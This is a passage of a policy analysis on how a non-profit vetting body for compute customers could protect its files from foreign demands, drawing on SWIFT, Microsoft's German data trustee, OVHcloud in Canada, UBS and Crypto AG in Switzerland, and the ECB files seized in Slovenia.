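The two sides agreed to hold the next joint review in early 2024, but they do not appear to have published a report since the sixth. The agreement remains in use, and the European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), a counter-terrorism plan from February, recommends it as a source of leads.

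The same plan revives an idea from 2010, when the EU approved the agreement and wanted to build its own system to search the data in Europe, so that it could send less to Washington. The European Commission's *A European terrorist finance tracking system (EU TFTS)* (2013) examined the idea, and the Commission decided the case for it was not strong enough. The Commission now wants a system by 2030 that would also cover crypto-asset transfers and payments within the EU, including the euro transfers that the Treasury may not request. This might reduce how much of European customers' data goes abroad, but it would let their own governments see more of it.

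### Was it the server or the bargaining?

One explanation for SWIFT's compliance is that its data was in Virginia, and the dates support this. The Treasury received European messages while SWIFT kept copies there, lost access to many of them the day SWIFT stopped doing so, and regained access only through an agreement with the EU.

Yet SWIFT kept an office and a data centre in the United States, and American courts can order a company to produce records that it controls abroad, as they did with the Bank of Nova Scotia. The Treasury could have told SWIFT's American arm to hand over the European messages and asked a court to fine it if it refused. It is not publicly known to have tried this during the seven-month gap. The American arm could have argued that it did not control the European servers, and a court fight would have angered governments whose police the Treasury needed help from. Moving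 the data therefore made a demand slower and politically harder, but may not have put the data beyond American law.

The other explanation, that the move gave Europe the power to bargain, is also true, but it is easy to overstate what Europe won because some safeguards already existed. The Treasury had promised in 2007 to search the data only for terrorism, and SWIFT's own representatives were watching the searches even earlier. The 2010 agreement turned promises into a treaty and added Europol's check, a permanent European overseer and the exclusion of euro transfers within Europe. It also allowed the EU to end the arrangement.

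SWIFT benefited much less. Once the data was in Europe, the decision passed from its executives to EU governments, most of which wanted the programme to continue. Only the Parliament insisted on better terms, and it had gained its veto just ten weeks before the vote.

The non-profit would run the same risk if it moved every customer file from Virginia to Dublin. Washington would have to ask the EU for help, and the EU might want something in return, such as easier chip licences for European data centres. After such a deal, the Singapore company's ownership chart could go to BIS under a European order. The deal might give the company an overseer and a deletion date, which an American subpoena would not, but it would not keep the chart secret.

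### Disconnecting Iranian and Russian banks

SWIFT's hosts can order it to cut off banks as well as hand over data. In March 2012 the EU banned financial messaging services for listed Iranian banks, as part of its sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. SWIFT disconnected them within days. It had never cut off banks in this way before, and its chief executive called the step extraordinary. SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after the nuclear deal.

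The EU did the same to seven Russian banks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It adopted the ban on 1 March, effective 12 March, and later added other banks, including Sberbank, Russia's largest. SWIFT says it is politically neutral and leaves sanctions to governments, but this means it carries out its host's sanctions. The EU could likewise forbid a Dublin vetting body from serving certain customers or sending its conclusions to a particular country, and give it less than two weeks to comply.

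SWIFT's suspension of several Iranian banks in November 2018 is more worrying, because the EU had not ordered it. President Trump had left the nuclear deal and restored American sanctions on Iran, and the US Treasury had warned SWIFT that it could face sanctions if it kept serving the listed banks. The EU had just extended its blocking statute to forbid European companies to comply with these American sanctions. SWIFT called the suspension regrettable and said it was protecting the stability of the global financial system, without mentioning the sanctions. Neither Belgium nor the EU is publicly known to have punished SWIFT.

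Four years earlier, when campaigners wanted SWIFT to cut off Russian and Israeli banks, it had said that it would not disconnect anyone because of political pressure. It had thousands of members, no real competitor and a European law on its side, but its members could not do without dollars. The non-profit's clients depend on American chips in much the same way.

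## Microsoft's German data trustee and the European clouds that followed

Moving its messages to Europe made them harder for the US Treasury to get, but SWIFT still controlled them. In Germany, Microsoft ran the data centres while a German company held the keys. If an American court ordered Microsoft to hand over a customer's files, Microsoft could reply that it had no way to read them. Several European clouds have since developed the idea, and a vetting body could apply parts of it to its customer files.

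### Microsoft without the keys

Microsoft announced the plan in Berlin on 11 November 2015, after American surveillance scandals had alarmed Europeans (*Microsoft agrees to store customer data in privacy-minded Germany*, 2015). It was still fighting the warrant for the Dublin inbox, after losing in the lower courts. Its partner was T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's unit for corporate customers (Deutsche Telekom, 2015). The service, Microsoft Cloud Germany, opened in September 2016 with data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg, linked by their own network inside Germany.

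The law professor Paul Schwartz describes how Microsoft and T-Systems divided the work in *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*. Microsoft built the network and supplied the software. T-Systems, as "data trustee", controlled entry to the buildings, logins to the systems that processed customer data, and the encryption keys. A Microsoft engineer who needed to repair a mail server had to ask T-Systems for access. T-Systems checked the request, let the engineer into that one service, supervised the work and closed the access when the job was done. Contracts bound Microsoft, T-Systems and the customer to these rules. T-Systems also responded to any demand for data from a government or a private litigant.

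This arrangement was meant to defeat an American order under the test of possession, custody or control, whether a court looked at Microsoft's legal right to the data, which the contract removed, or its practical ability to read it, which the encryption removed. Schwartz concludes that Microsoft would have had a strong defence because it would have possessed only encrypted data, and that it could have referred American investigators to T-Systems. German law would initially have governed T-Systems' response. Schwartz acknowledges Microsoft's support for the research, but the reasoning follows closely from the wording of the CLOUD Act.

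The defence had at least two weak points. Software has to decrypt data to work on it, and Microsoft wrote the software, so prosecutors could have asked a judge to make Microsoft change the next update. This was plausible in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the matter after it got into the phone another way. The second weak point was that the trustee's parent, Deutsche Telekom, is the majority owner of T-Mobile US, one of the largest American mobile phone companies. That would have given an American court a reason to claim authority over Deutsche Telekom.

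The arrangement also did not protect customers' files from the German authorities. A German judge could order T-Systems to open a customer's files. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, had given the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, access to cables in Frankfurt from 2004 to 2008, and the BND shared some of what it collected with the American NSA.

The analyst Michael Cherry warned at the outset that no American or European court had tested the model (Cherry (2015), in *Data Trustees May Address Customers' Privacy Concerns*), and none is known to have done so before the service closed.

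### Why it closed

On 31 August 2018 Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for its German cloud and stopped adding services to it. It said customers' needs had shifted and the cloud's isolation limited the "flexibility and consistency" they now wanted. Two years later it announced that the service would close on 29 October 2021, according to Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany*.

The isolation that protected customers also made the service worse. Petri's *Changes to Azure Germany Operations* explains that companies could not add the German cloud to their existing Microsoft accounts, so those that used both had to administer two separate systems. New features arrived later than elsewhere, and the service cost more. Microsoft offered its German customers a move to ordinary data centres in Berlin and Frankfurt, which kept data in Germany but had no trustee.

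Microsoft stopped taking customers five months after Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which was awkward timing for anyone who had bought the service for legal protection. The Act made control over data decisive, and the trustee was designed to remove Microsoft's control. But most customers evidently valued newer features more than protection from an order they might never face.

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, about the company's ordinary cloud service. It asked whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. He said he could not, but that this had never happened. Any company subject to the CLOUD Act would have to give a similar answer.

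### Local companies running American software

The German trustee guarded data centres that belonged to Microsoft's service. In the newer arrangements, a European company runs the whole cloud, and an American company supplies the software. Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud and office software. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software. Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, offers Microsoft's products to German public authorities.

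Bleu and S3NS were designed to meet the requirements of SecNumCloud, a qualification that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services. S3NS obtained it in December 2025. Since 2022 the requirements have included protection from non-European law:

- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU.
- No single company from outside the EU may hold more than 24 per cent of the provider's shares or votes, and such companies together may not hold more than 39 per cent.
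- A supplier from outside the EU, or one under non-European control, must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data.

The qualification lasts three years, with an audit every year, according to EconoTimes. The audits are an advantage over the German trustee, because customers do not have to take the provider's word for the separation.

European operators still depend on software updates from American companies. If the US government banned the export of those updates, Bleu and S3NS could keep running for a time, but they might be unable to fix security flaws. Their owners also do business in the United States. Thales, the parent of S3NS, for example, supplies electronic passport covers and biometric systems to the US Department of Homeland Security. An American official who wanted something from S3NS could put pressure on Thales without sending S3NS an order.

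### The Commission's four levels

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set common rules for public bodies that buy cloud services. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Commission's two main reasons are that Europe has too few data centres and that it relies on a small number of foreign cloud companies. European providers had about 29 per cent of their home market in 2017 and have a smaller share now.

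Member states would have to assess the risks to their sovereignty before buying cloud services for critical public work, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. They would then choose among four levels of protection, which Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises:

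1. The provider uses infrastructure in the EU.
2. The provider can also demonstrate independence from governments outside the EU.
3. The provider is under EU ownership and control and meets criteria for its staff.
4. The provider has full transparency and control over its supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU.

Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) points out that American companies' European data centres already meet the first level. The third level excludes them by definition. The second is harder to judge, because a company that must obey American orders could struggle to show that it is independent of the US government.

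The proposal also favours open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and modify. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) calls this a structural challenge to companies that sell proprietary software. The law firm adds that the Commission could later, without a new act, widen the duty to assess risks. The European Parliament and the member states must both approve the proposal before it becomes law, and the member states are aiming for adoption in the last quarter of 2027.

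Heiber (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, objects to the ownership test and argues that nationality alone should not disqualify a company. He points out that the US government trusts European-owned firms with some of its most sensitive work. For example, Leonardo DRS, which has an Italian parent, develops key components for the US Navy's ballistic missile submarines.

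Heiber has a point about blanket exclusion, but the example also supports the European side. Leonardo DRS works under agreements with the Pentagon that restrict its foreign parent's influence and deny the parent access to classified information. The United States therefore accepts foreign ownership under these restrictions, and Microsoft offered its German customers a roughly similar arrangement. A European rule on the same lines could admit American companies that gave up access to the data, instead of excluding them for their nationality.

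### Canada's order to OVHcloud

OVHcloud, a French company based in Roubaix, would pass most tests of European ownership. Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* notes that it presents itself as a protector of European data sovereignty. In April 2024 the Canadian federal police obtained an order requiring OVHcloud to hand over information about the customers behind four IP addresses, on servers in France, Britain and Australia. The police wanted subscriber details and connection data, not the contents of messages, so the order covered much the same kind of information as a compute customer's file.

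The order named both the French parent and its subsidiary in Montreal, a separate company that runs Canadian data centres. The subsidiary had no technical access to the parent's European data, according to court documents described in heise online's *Canadian Court*. OVHcloud preserved the data and asked the police to request it through the legal assistance treaty between Canada and France. The French justice ministry offered to speed up such a request, but the police insisted on direct disclosure.

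Judge Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice ruled for the police on 25 September 2025. *What digital sovereignty?* (privacylawyer.ca, 2025), by a lawyer who advises companies on police demands, sets out the judge's reasoning. She found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, in part because the group had data centres there and described itself on its website as a single global business. She also found that the subsidiary had enough possession or control of the data. The subsidiary had once given police the details of a customer whose IP address was in Germany, and it had been able to have the data in this case preserved. She held that the police could choose between a Canadian order and the treaty, and that national security outweighed the conflict with French law.

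That conflict arises from France's blocking law of 1968. A government reply in the Assemblée nationale's *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud* explains its two main prohibitions. Nobody may give foreign authorities information that touches on France's security, sovereignty, public order or essential economic interests, and evidence for foreign legal proceedings must go through treaty channels. A person who breaks the law risks six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, and a company risks a fine of €90,000. The economy ministry's office for economic security twice confirmed in writing that the law covered the data the Canadians wanted.

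The judge accepted that the French blocking law applied but saw no real risk of prosecution. France's enforcement record supports that view. The best-known conviction under the law dates from 2007, when France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought information for an American lawsuit. The US Supreme Court's Aérospatiale ruling let American judges order disclosure despite the same law. A company that ignores a Canadian production order can be fined up to C$250,000, more than the maximum French fine for obeying it.

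The privacylawyer.ca post argues that the judge applied the earlier cases too broadly. In the leading one, from 2018, a court in British Columbia allowed an order against the American website Craigslist, which had no office in Canada. An Alberta court later followed it in a case about Facebook, according to McCarthy Tétrault. But Craigslist had already said it would comply with a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud's parent denied that the court had any authority over it. The post also objects that the subsidiary's earlier help showed cooperation rather than control.

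These objections are strong, and the ruling also goes further than the American cases from the 1980s. The Bank of Nova Scotia had its own office in Miami, and the Swiss trading company Marc Rich was itself a suspect. OVHcloud's parent operated in Canada through a separate company, and nobody suspected either company of the crime under investigation.

In October 2025, OVHcloud asked a higher Ontario court to review the decision, but the result is not publicly known. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged the parent and the subsidiary with failing to comply with the order and obstructing justice. Both companies say they will contest the charges. In March, the French government had declined to comment on the case except to repeat that its law covers data on servers in France and that it opposes any attempt to bypass the treaties.

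### Rules a vetting body could copy

The non-profit could use the trustee model to deny its suppliers control of the files, but it could not give up control itself. Its analysts have to read passports and ownership charts, so it will always control the files in a way that Microsoft did not control its German customers' data. The company that hosts the database should hold no keys, and an engineer who repairs the software should have access only for one task, under supervision. The drawbacks that ended the German service would matter less to the non-profit, because a few thousand customer files do not need the newest cloud features.

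SecNumCloud's ownership limits would have to be adapted for a non-profit, which has no shareholders. The nearest equivalents are votes, vetoes, the right to appoint directors, and funding. Suppose the three data centres were members of a Dublin body with equal votes, and non-EU companies owned the Virginia and Johor operators. Each of those two would hold 33 per cent of the votes, above the individual limit of 24, and together they would hold 67 per cent, above the joint limit of 39. The non-profit would do better to give its customers no votes and appoint independent directors. It should also apply a similar limit to income, because an operator that pays a third of the budget has influence even without a vote.

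The non-profit could choose open-source software that its own staff can maintain. If it uses an American product, it should test each update before installing it and make sure the database can run for months without updates. These precautions would not help the data centres, whose chips would still need American licences.

The ownership limits would not have protected OVHcloud, because they restrict a provider's shareholders and OVHcloud's exposure came from a subsidiary. The non-profit should therefore avoid setting up companies in Virginia or Johor. It could hire independent local firms to meet customers and collect papers, give them no access to the database, and require them to delete their copies once the originals reach Dublin. It should also send every foreign demand through the treaty channel, even those it would willingly answer, because OVHcloud's subsidiary had once helped the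 police and a judge later treated that help as evidence of control.

Under these rules, the non-profit would still have a virtual presence. It combines a customer's orders from all three sites, so it can hardly claim that its work for the Virginia site is unrelated to the file in Dublin. An American judge who followed the Ontario reasoning could point to the non-profit's contract with the Virginia operator, and the non-profit could remove that link only by dropping the operator as a client.

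## A seat in Switzerland: UBS client files and Crypto AG

The Ontario judge could discount France's blocking law partly because France rarely enforces it. Switzerland has a stricter one and convicts people under it. It is also outside the EU and NATO, and organisations that want some distance from the great powers have settled there for more than a century. If the non-profit moved to Zurich, the Dublin data centre could send it a director's passport without standard contractual clauses, because the European Commission has decided that Switzerland protects personal data adequately.

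### Article 271 and the hosting tradition

Bank secrecy, the best-known Swiss protection, would not cover the non-profit because it is not a bank. The Banking Act of 1934 made it a crime for bank staff to reveal clients' affairs, and offenders now risk up to three years in prison. The non-profit would have to rely on the Criminal Code instead.

Article 271 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937, on droit-bilingue.ch) forbids anyone on Swiss soil to do a public authority's work for a foreign state without permission. The usual penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison. Mondaq's *New precedent does not provide clear guidance* traces the article to a 1935 law against foreign spies. Swiss law treats collecting evidence as a job for the authorities, so it can be a crime for someone in Zurich to answer a foreign subpoena. In November 2021 the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a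 man who had given an asset manager's client files to the US Justice Department. A company may send a foreign authority its own papers, but not confidential details that identify other people, and customer files contain many such details.

Article 271 could also apply to the non-profit's ordinary work. Checking customers is normally private work, but a Swiss prosecutor might not consider it private if an analyst in Zurich collects ownership papers so that BIS can apply American law. The non-profit would be wise to get a permit first, and would then depend on the government to renew it.

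The government has used permits to relax Article 271 when it caused problems for Swiss companies. In 2013 it let banks apply for permission to cooperate with an American tax investigation, and about 80 of them reached settlements. In October 2026 it let technology companies apply for permits, valid for up to two years, to send data directly to EU prosecutors who order it under the e-Evidence Regulation. Steiger (2026), in *Schweizer Tech-Unternehmen dürfen Kundendaten direkt an EU-Strafverfolgungsbehörden herausgeben*, explains that these companies had risked breaking either EU or Swiss law. A customer who chose a Swiss custodian because of Article 271 has no say in such permits.

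Geneva hosts about 40 international organisations and the UN's European headquarters, and SWIFT backs up its European messages in Switzerland. The Swiss government can also grant legal immunities to some private bodies, and has done so for the International Committee of the Red Cross, an association under Swiss law.

The RISC-V Foundation, an American non-profit that looked after an open standard for designing chips, moved to Switzerland because of the same kind of American power that worries the vetting non-profit's customers. In November 2019 it announced that it would move because foreign members feared American trade restrictions. It had more than 325 members, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, said the foundation had faced no restrictions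 so far and that the board's vote was unanimous, The Elec reported.

The move shows that companies value a Swiss seat, but it is little evidence of how well such a seat protects secrets, because RISC-V publishes its standard. In 2023 members of Congress still asked the Commerce Department to restrict Americans' work on RISC-V with Chinese companies, which the department could do wherever the organisation was based.

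### UBS and the first 255 names

In 2000 UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, bought the American brokerage Paine Webber and agreed to report certain American clients' income to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, UBS bankers then helped clients avoid this reporting by opening accounts in the names of sham companies. Prosecutors counted about 3,800 trips by Swiss bankers to the United States in 2004 to discuss clients' accounts.

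By February 2009 the prosecutors were preparing to indict the bank. An indictment can ruin a financial company before any trial, because clients and trading partners leave. The Swiss state had rescued UBS four months earlier, and the bank's balance sheet was more than three times the country's annual economic output. On 18 February the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered UBS to give the Justice Department the files of 255 clients. The same day UBS agreed to pay $780 million in a settlement, and the prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it kept to the terms.

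The clients sued and won in January 2010, almost eleven months after FINMA's order. In July 2011 the Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht) reversed that ruling. The court's *Übergabe von Kundendaten der UBS durch die Finanzmarktaufsicht (FINMA) an das US-Justizdepartement* (2011) explains that the Banking Act gave FINMA no power to lift bank secrecy, but that FINMA could rely on the "general police powers clause", which lets Swiss authorities act without a specific law to avert a serious and imminent danger. The court accepted that an indictment would probably have bankrupted UBS and badly damaged the economy, and that FINMA had acted with the government's consent. The same clause could override a law written to keep the non-profit's files secret.

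### From 52,000 accounts to 4,450

The day after the settlement, the US government asked a court in Miami to enforce an IRS "John Doe" summons, which demands records on taxpayers whom the agency cannot yet name. The summons sought the names behind 52,000 UBS accounts. This time Switzerland resisted, telling the judge that its law allowed disclosure only through official channels between governments, Swissinfo reported. In July 2009 the justice ministry said it was ready to explicitly forbid UBS to comply, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Swiss Law Prohibits Handing Over Client Information* (2009). The Swiss government also threatened to take "effective control of the data at UBS", according to Swissinfo's *Government takes action in UBS files case*.

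According to a commentary in legalanthology.ch's *U.S.A. Petitioner vs. UBS AG*, that threat helped persuade the judge to pause the case. The two governments then negotiated an agreement and signed it on 19 August. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *UBS* (2009) sets out the terms. The United States would stop enforcing the summons and instead ask for data under the existing tax treaty. Switzerland would decide within a year whether to disclose each of about 4,450 accounts, and clients could appeal to a Swiss court. Some 70 lawyers, tax specialists and auditors would work through the files.

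One client appealed, and on 21 January 2010 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the client. The treaty allowed disclosure only for "tax fraud and the like", and the court's *Legal Assistance Proceedings in the Case of UBS* (2010) explains that this did not include merely failing to declare income or file an American tax form. The two governments had agreed on a broader definition in August, but the judges held that such an agreement could not change the treaty.

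The government concluded that the ruling blocked disclosure in about 4,200 of the 4,450 cases, and that the Americans might return to the Miami court. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Federal Council Aims to Execute UBS Agreement with USA* (2010) describes the government's solution, which the Swiss court had suggested. If parliament approved the agreement, it would rank as a treaty and take precedence over the older treaty. The upper house passed it on 9 June by 31 votes to 9, and the lower house on 15 June by 81 to 61, with 53 abstentions. Parliament also decided not to let voters challenge it in a referendum, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Parliament approves UBS Agreement* (2010). The Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *UBS case* (2026) reports that the Federal Administrative Court rejected another client's complaint in July and that the IRS withdrew the summons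 for good in November.

Less than five months after the clients won in court, a new law overrode their victory, and it applied to accounts they had opened years earlier. Similarly, a customer that uploads its owners' passports in 2027 would depend on what the Swiss parliament decides in 2031, because the non-profit would still have the passports on file.

The American threat of indictment produced 255 files immediately, because UBS could not risk losing its large American business. The Swiss government was willing to order the bank to disobey the summons, however, and Washington settled for less than a tenth of the accounts it had asked for. That figure makes the Swiss defence look better than it was, because nearly 15,000 American taxpayers reported their own foreign accounts during an IRS amnesty in 2009, many of them afraid that their bank would name them first. In March 2009, a month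 after the first handover, the Swiss government also decided to adopt international rules that eased bank secrecy for foreign clients, according to Geiser.

### Who owned Crypto AG

The UBS clients found out what had happened to their files, but customers of Crypto AG, another Swiss company, did not know for decades that they had anything to worry about.

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish maker of cipher machines, founded Crypto AG in 1952, and American intelligence had some influence over its products from the beginning. Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair* reports that the company's first Swiss-made machine was so good that the Americans had a special manual written to give certain customers codes that were easy to crack. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service BND secretly bought the company. The BND sold its share to the CIA in the early 1990s, and the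 CIA kept the business until 2018.

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. A cipher machine hides a message by mixing it with a stream of characters that should look random to anyone without the key. The intelligence agencies had the machines designed so that the stream contained patterns that let them read messages without the key. The machines still encrypted and decrypted correctly, so a customer that tested one would notice nothing wrong.

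Some customers became suspicious. Argentina complained after the Falklands War of 1982, but a company representative persuaded it that only an older voice scrambler was at risk. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the owners, and held him for nine months. Swiss federal police investigated the company after his release and reported no evidence of rigged machines.

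Journalists revealed the ownership in February 2020, and the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee published its findings that November. It found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known about the owners since 1993. The service used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages but did not inform the responsible minister, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation and commentary. Philippe Bauer, a member of the committee, said the eavesdropping had served the country and had helped during a hostage crisis in Libya, Swissinfo reported.

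Swiss neutrality made the machines easier to sell, but it gave customers no way to check who controlled the company. They could not count on the Swiss government to warn them either, because the officials who knew were using the intelligence themselves. The Singapore company would be in the same position if the non-profit could offer only its Zurich address as assurance. The company would need to see who funds the non-profit, who appoints its directors and who wrote its software, and to have an expert of its own choosing inspect the system. The non-profit asks customers for an ownership chart that goes up to the ultimate parent, so it could hardly refuse to publish its own.

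### Proton and the surveillance rules

Proton, a Geneva company that sells encrypted email, has built much of its business on Swiss privacy law, but it must still obey Swiss orders. In 2021, French police investigating a climate activist sent a request through the Swiss authorities, who ordered Proton to record the activist's IP address, which then went to France.

In January 2025 the Swiss government proposed wider surveillance duties for online services. *Digital companies balk at Swiss plans to tighten surveillance rules* (Tar, 2025) reports that larger providers would have to identify their users, store metadata (records of who communicated and when) for six months and, in some cases, give the authorities real-time access. Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, said the only roughly equivalent law in Europe was Russia's. According to The Record, a Swiss official, Jean-Louis Biberstein, replied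 that strict safeguards would prevent mass surveillance and that the rules were needed to fight cyberattacks, organised crime and terrorism.

Proton responded by keeping the servers for its new AI assistant out of Switzerland, as Swissinfo's *Proton does not trust Switzerland to host its AI servers* (2025) reported in July. Samuel Bendahan, a member of parliament, shared Proton's concerns but objected to a company using money to pressure a democracy, according to Le News' *Proton freezes Swiss investment over surveillance fears* (2025).

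Under this pressure, both houses of parliament called for a fundamental revision and a new public consultation (Galaxus, *VÜPF revision*). The government agreed to commission an independent study of the impact first, which Alexis Roussel of the privacy company NymVPN expected to cause a delay of at least two years (TechRadar, *Switzerland will revise proposed law change after backlash from tech industry*). But the government has not dropped its plan to extend the rules. In June, a commentary in Bilanz's *Datenschutz* (2026) warned that the plan would do irreparable damage, and the dispute continued in September (Zhang 2026, *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry*). As of December 2026, the new rules are not in force.

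The proposal was aimed at communications services, so it might cover the non-profit's upload portal but probably not its ownership charts. It is more worrying that the government drafted it as an ordinance, which it can adopt without a vote in parliament. Proton could resist because it has millions of users and provides jobs that Geneva would not want to lose. A small non-profit would have less leverage, since the government might not notice if it left.

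The Swiss intelligence service is another risk. In late 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that the service's surveillance of radio and cable traffic violated fundamental rights, but gave the authorities five years to fix the problem, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (2025). A customer in Singapore should therefore encrypt a passport scan before sending it to Zurich.

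### A Swiss body with no American assets

UBS's main weakness was that American prosecutors could threaten its US brokerage. The non-profit would avoid this weakness if it kept its staff, money and servers out of the United States. Its collapse would not endanger the Swiss economy, so the Swiss authorities would struggle to justify using their emergency power. UBS had also admitted helping clients cheat the IRS, while the non-profit would only be checking customers.

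However, Swiss ministers would have less reason to defy the US government over a body with a few dozen employees than they had over UBS. They defended UBS in the Miami case because banking was a national industry and the bank was too big to lose.

It is also hard to avoid having any American assets. Wegelin, a Swiss private bank founded in 1741, had no branches outside Switzerland and took on American clients who were leaving UBS. In 2012 American prosecutors indicted it and seized about $16 million from the UBS account in Connecticut that it used for dollar payments. Wegelin pleaded guilty in January 2013, agreed to pay a further $58 million and closed. The non-profit could ask its three data centres to pay in Swiss francs, but any fees the Virginia operator owed it would still be an asset in the United States that a court could freeze.

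Staff who travel outside Switzerland also risk arrest. A grand jury in Florida indicted the UBS executive Raoul Weil in 2008, and the court declared him a fugitive while he stayed in Switzerland. Italian police arrested him at a hotel in Bologna in 2013. A Florida jury acquitted him the next year, but an analyst whom an American court had held in contempt could also be arrested while visiting Italy.

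The non-profit's clients would be much closer to UBS's position, because they cannot do without American chips. Switzerland needs the chips too. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped Swiss imports of advanced AI chips, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. If a similar cap returned, the Swiss government might have to choose between keeping a Singapore company's file secret and getting chips for its own universities and companies.

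## Treaty immunity in court: the European Central Bank's files in Slovenia

A non-profit in Dublin or Zurich is subject to laws that its host country can change, as the Swiss parliament did for the UBS accounts in 2010. States can give up some of that power when they found an organisation together by treaty. They usually promise not to search its offices, seize its files or take it to court, and a member that later passes a conflicting law breaks that promise to all the others. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, has this kind of protection, but Slovenian police still seized some of its files.

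### What states promise

Most founding treaties borrow from the convention on privileges and immunities that the United Nations (1946) adopted in its first weeks. The convention begins with legal personality, which means that the organisation exists in law apart from its members and can sign contracts, own property and sue in its own name. It then grants several protections that would matter to a vetting body:

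- The organisation is immune from "every form of legal process", which would include a grand jury subpoena, unless it expressly waives its immunity in a particular case.
- Nobody may search or confiscate its property, wherever it is and whoever is holding it. The ban covers new legislation as well as police and court action.
- Its archives are inviolable, along with all other documents "belonging to it or held by it". The last three words would cover a passport scan that belongs to a customer.
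- It can hold money in any currency, free of financial controls.
- Officials are immune from legal process for what they say, write and do in their work, and immigration restrictions do not apply to them. A court could not jail an analyst for refusing to discuss a file.

The immunity belongs to the organisation, not to the people who work for it. The UN secretary-general must waive an official's immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. An analyst who took a bribe to approve a customer could therefore still face trial. But a government can pressure a director who has the power to waive immunity, and the customer has no say in the decision.

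The organisation also signs a headquarters agreement with its host government, which settles practical matters such as which buildings count as its premises and who may enter them. Some countries need a domestic law before their judges will apply the treaty or the agreement. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, so if Ireland, Malaysia and Switzerland founded a vetting body together, their treaty would not bind American courts.

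A private association does not gain treaty immunity by having members in many countries. Belgian and American authorities treated SWIFT like any other company. The *International Associations Statutes Series*, published by UIA, a Brussels institute that studies international associations, compares the UN-style conventions with draft treaties that would have defined these associations' legal relationship with their host governments. The treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in 1986 requires states to recognise a foreign association's legal personality but gives it no immunity. A host country can grant immunity as an exception, as Switzerland does for the International Committee of the Red Cross, but other countries need not respect it.

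### The search in Ljubljana

In 2015 Slovenian investigators were examining how the country's central bank had handled the 2013 restructuring of a commercial bank. They suspected several central bank staff, including the governor, of abusing their powers. The central bank gave the investigators some documents, but they believed it was withholding others.

On 6 July 2016, Slovenian police searched the Bank of Slovenia with orders from a Ljubljana court. They took every message in the governor's email account, everything from 2012 to 2014 on his desktop computer and laptop, the papers from those years in his office, and related files from the bank's server. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (2020) describes what happened next.

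The governor also sat on the ECB's Governing Council, which decides monetary policy, so some of the files were almost certain to concern the ECB's work. Slovenia's central bank raised this during the search, but the investigators continued. The ECB's president protested the same day. The authorities replied that they would consider objections once they had the documents. Later that month, the ECB proposed a way to identify its own files and decide which to release. The prosecutor called the proposal interference in his investigation.

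The ECB went to the Slovenian courts and lost in all of them. The administrative court dismissed its case in August 2016, and the supreme court dismissed its appeal in October. In November the Ljubljana court held that the documents were not ECB archives. Investigators spent the next four weeks copying the electronic files while an ECB representative watched and objected. The constitutional court rejected the ECB's case in April 2018, and by June the police had finished going through the material.

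### Whose files they were

The European Commission, which enforces EU law against member states, sued Slovenia in April 2019. Slovenia's best argument came from ordinary international law, under which an organisation's archives are the documents it owns or holds. These documents were in a national bank, and Slovenia argued that if they counted as EU archives, so did much of what was on the computer of any minister who attended meetings in Brussels.

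The judges answered that EU law has its own definition of archives. It covers all documents, of any date and in any medium, that EU institutions or their representatives and staff produce or receive in their duties and that relate to the EU's work. Zieliński, in *Inviolability of the archives of the European Central Bank*, notes how broad this definition is. The documents do not have to be in an EU building. On the point about ministers, the court held that a national central bank was not a "third party" that had merely received the ECB's papers, because the ECB and the national central banks have unusually close ties and run monetary policy together.

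Slovenia also argued that the ECB should have labelled its archives and kept them apart, and that nobody had shown any harm to monetary policy. The court required neither labels nor proof of harm. The Commission could not identify a single protected document because the Slovenian authorities still had everything they had seized, but the court held that so many documents taken from a man in that job must have included some protected ones.

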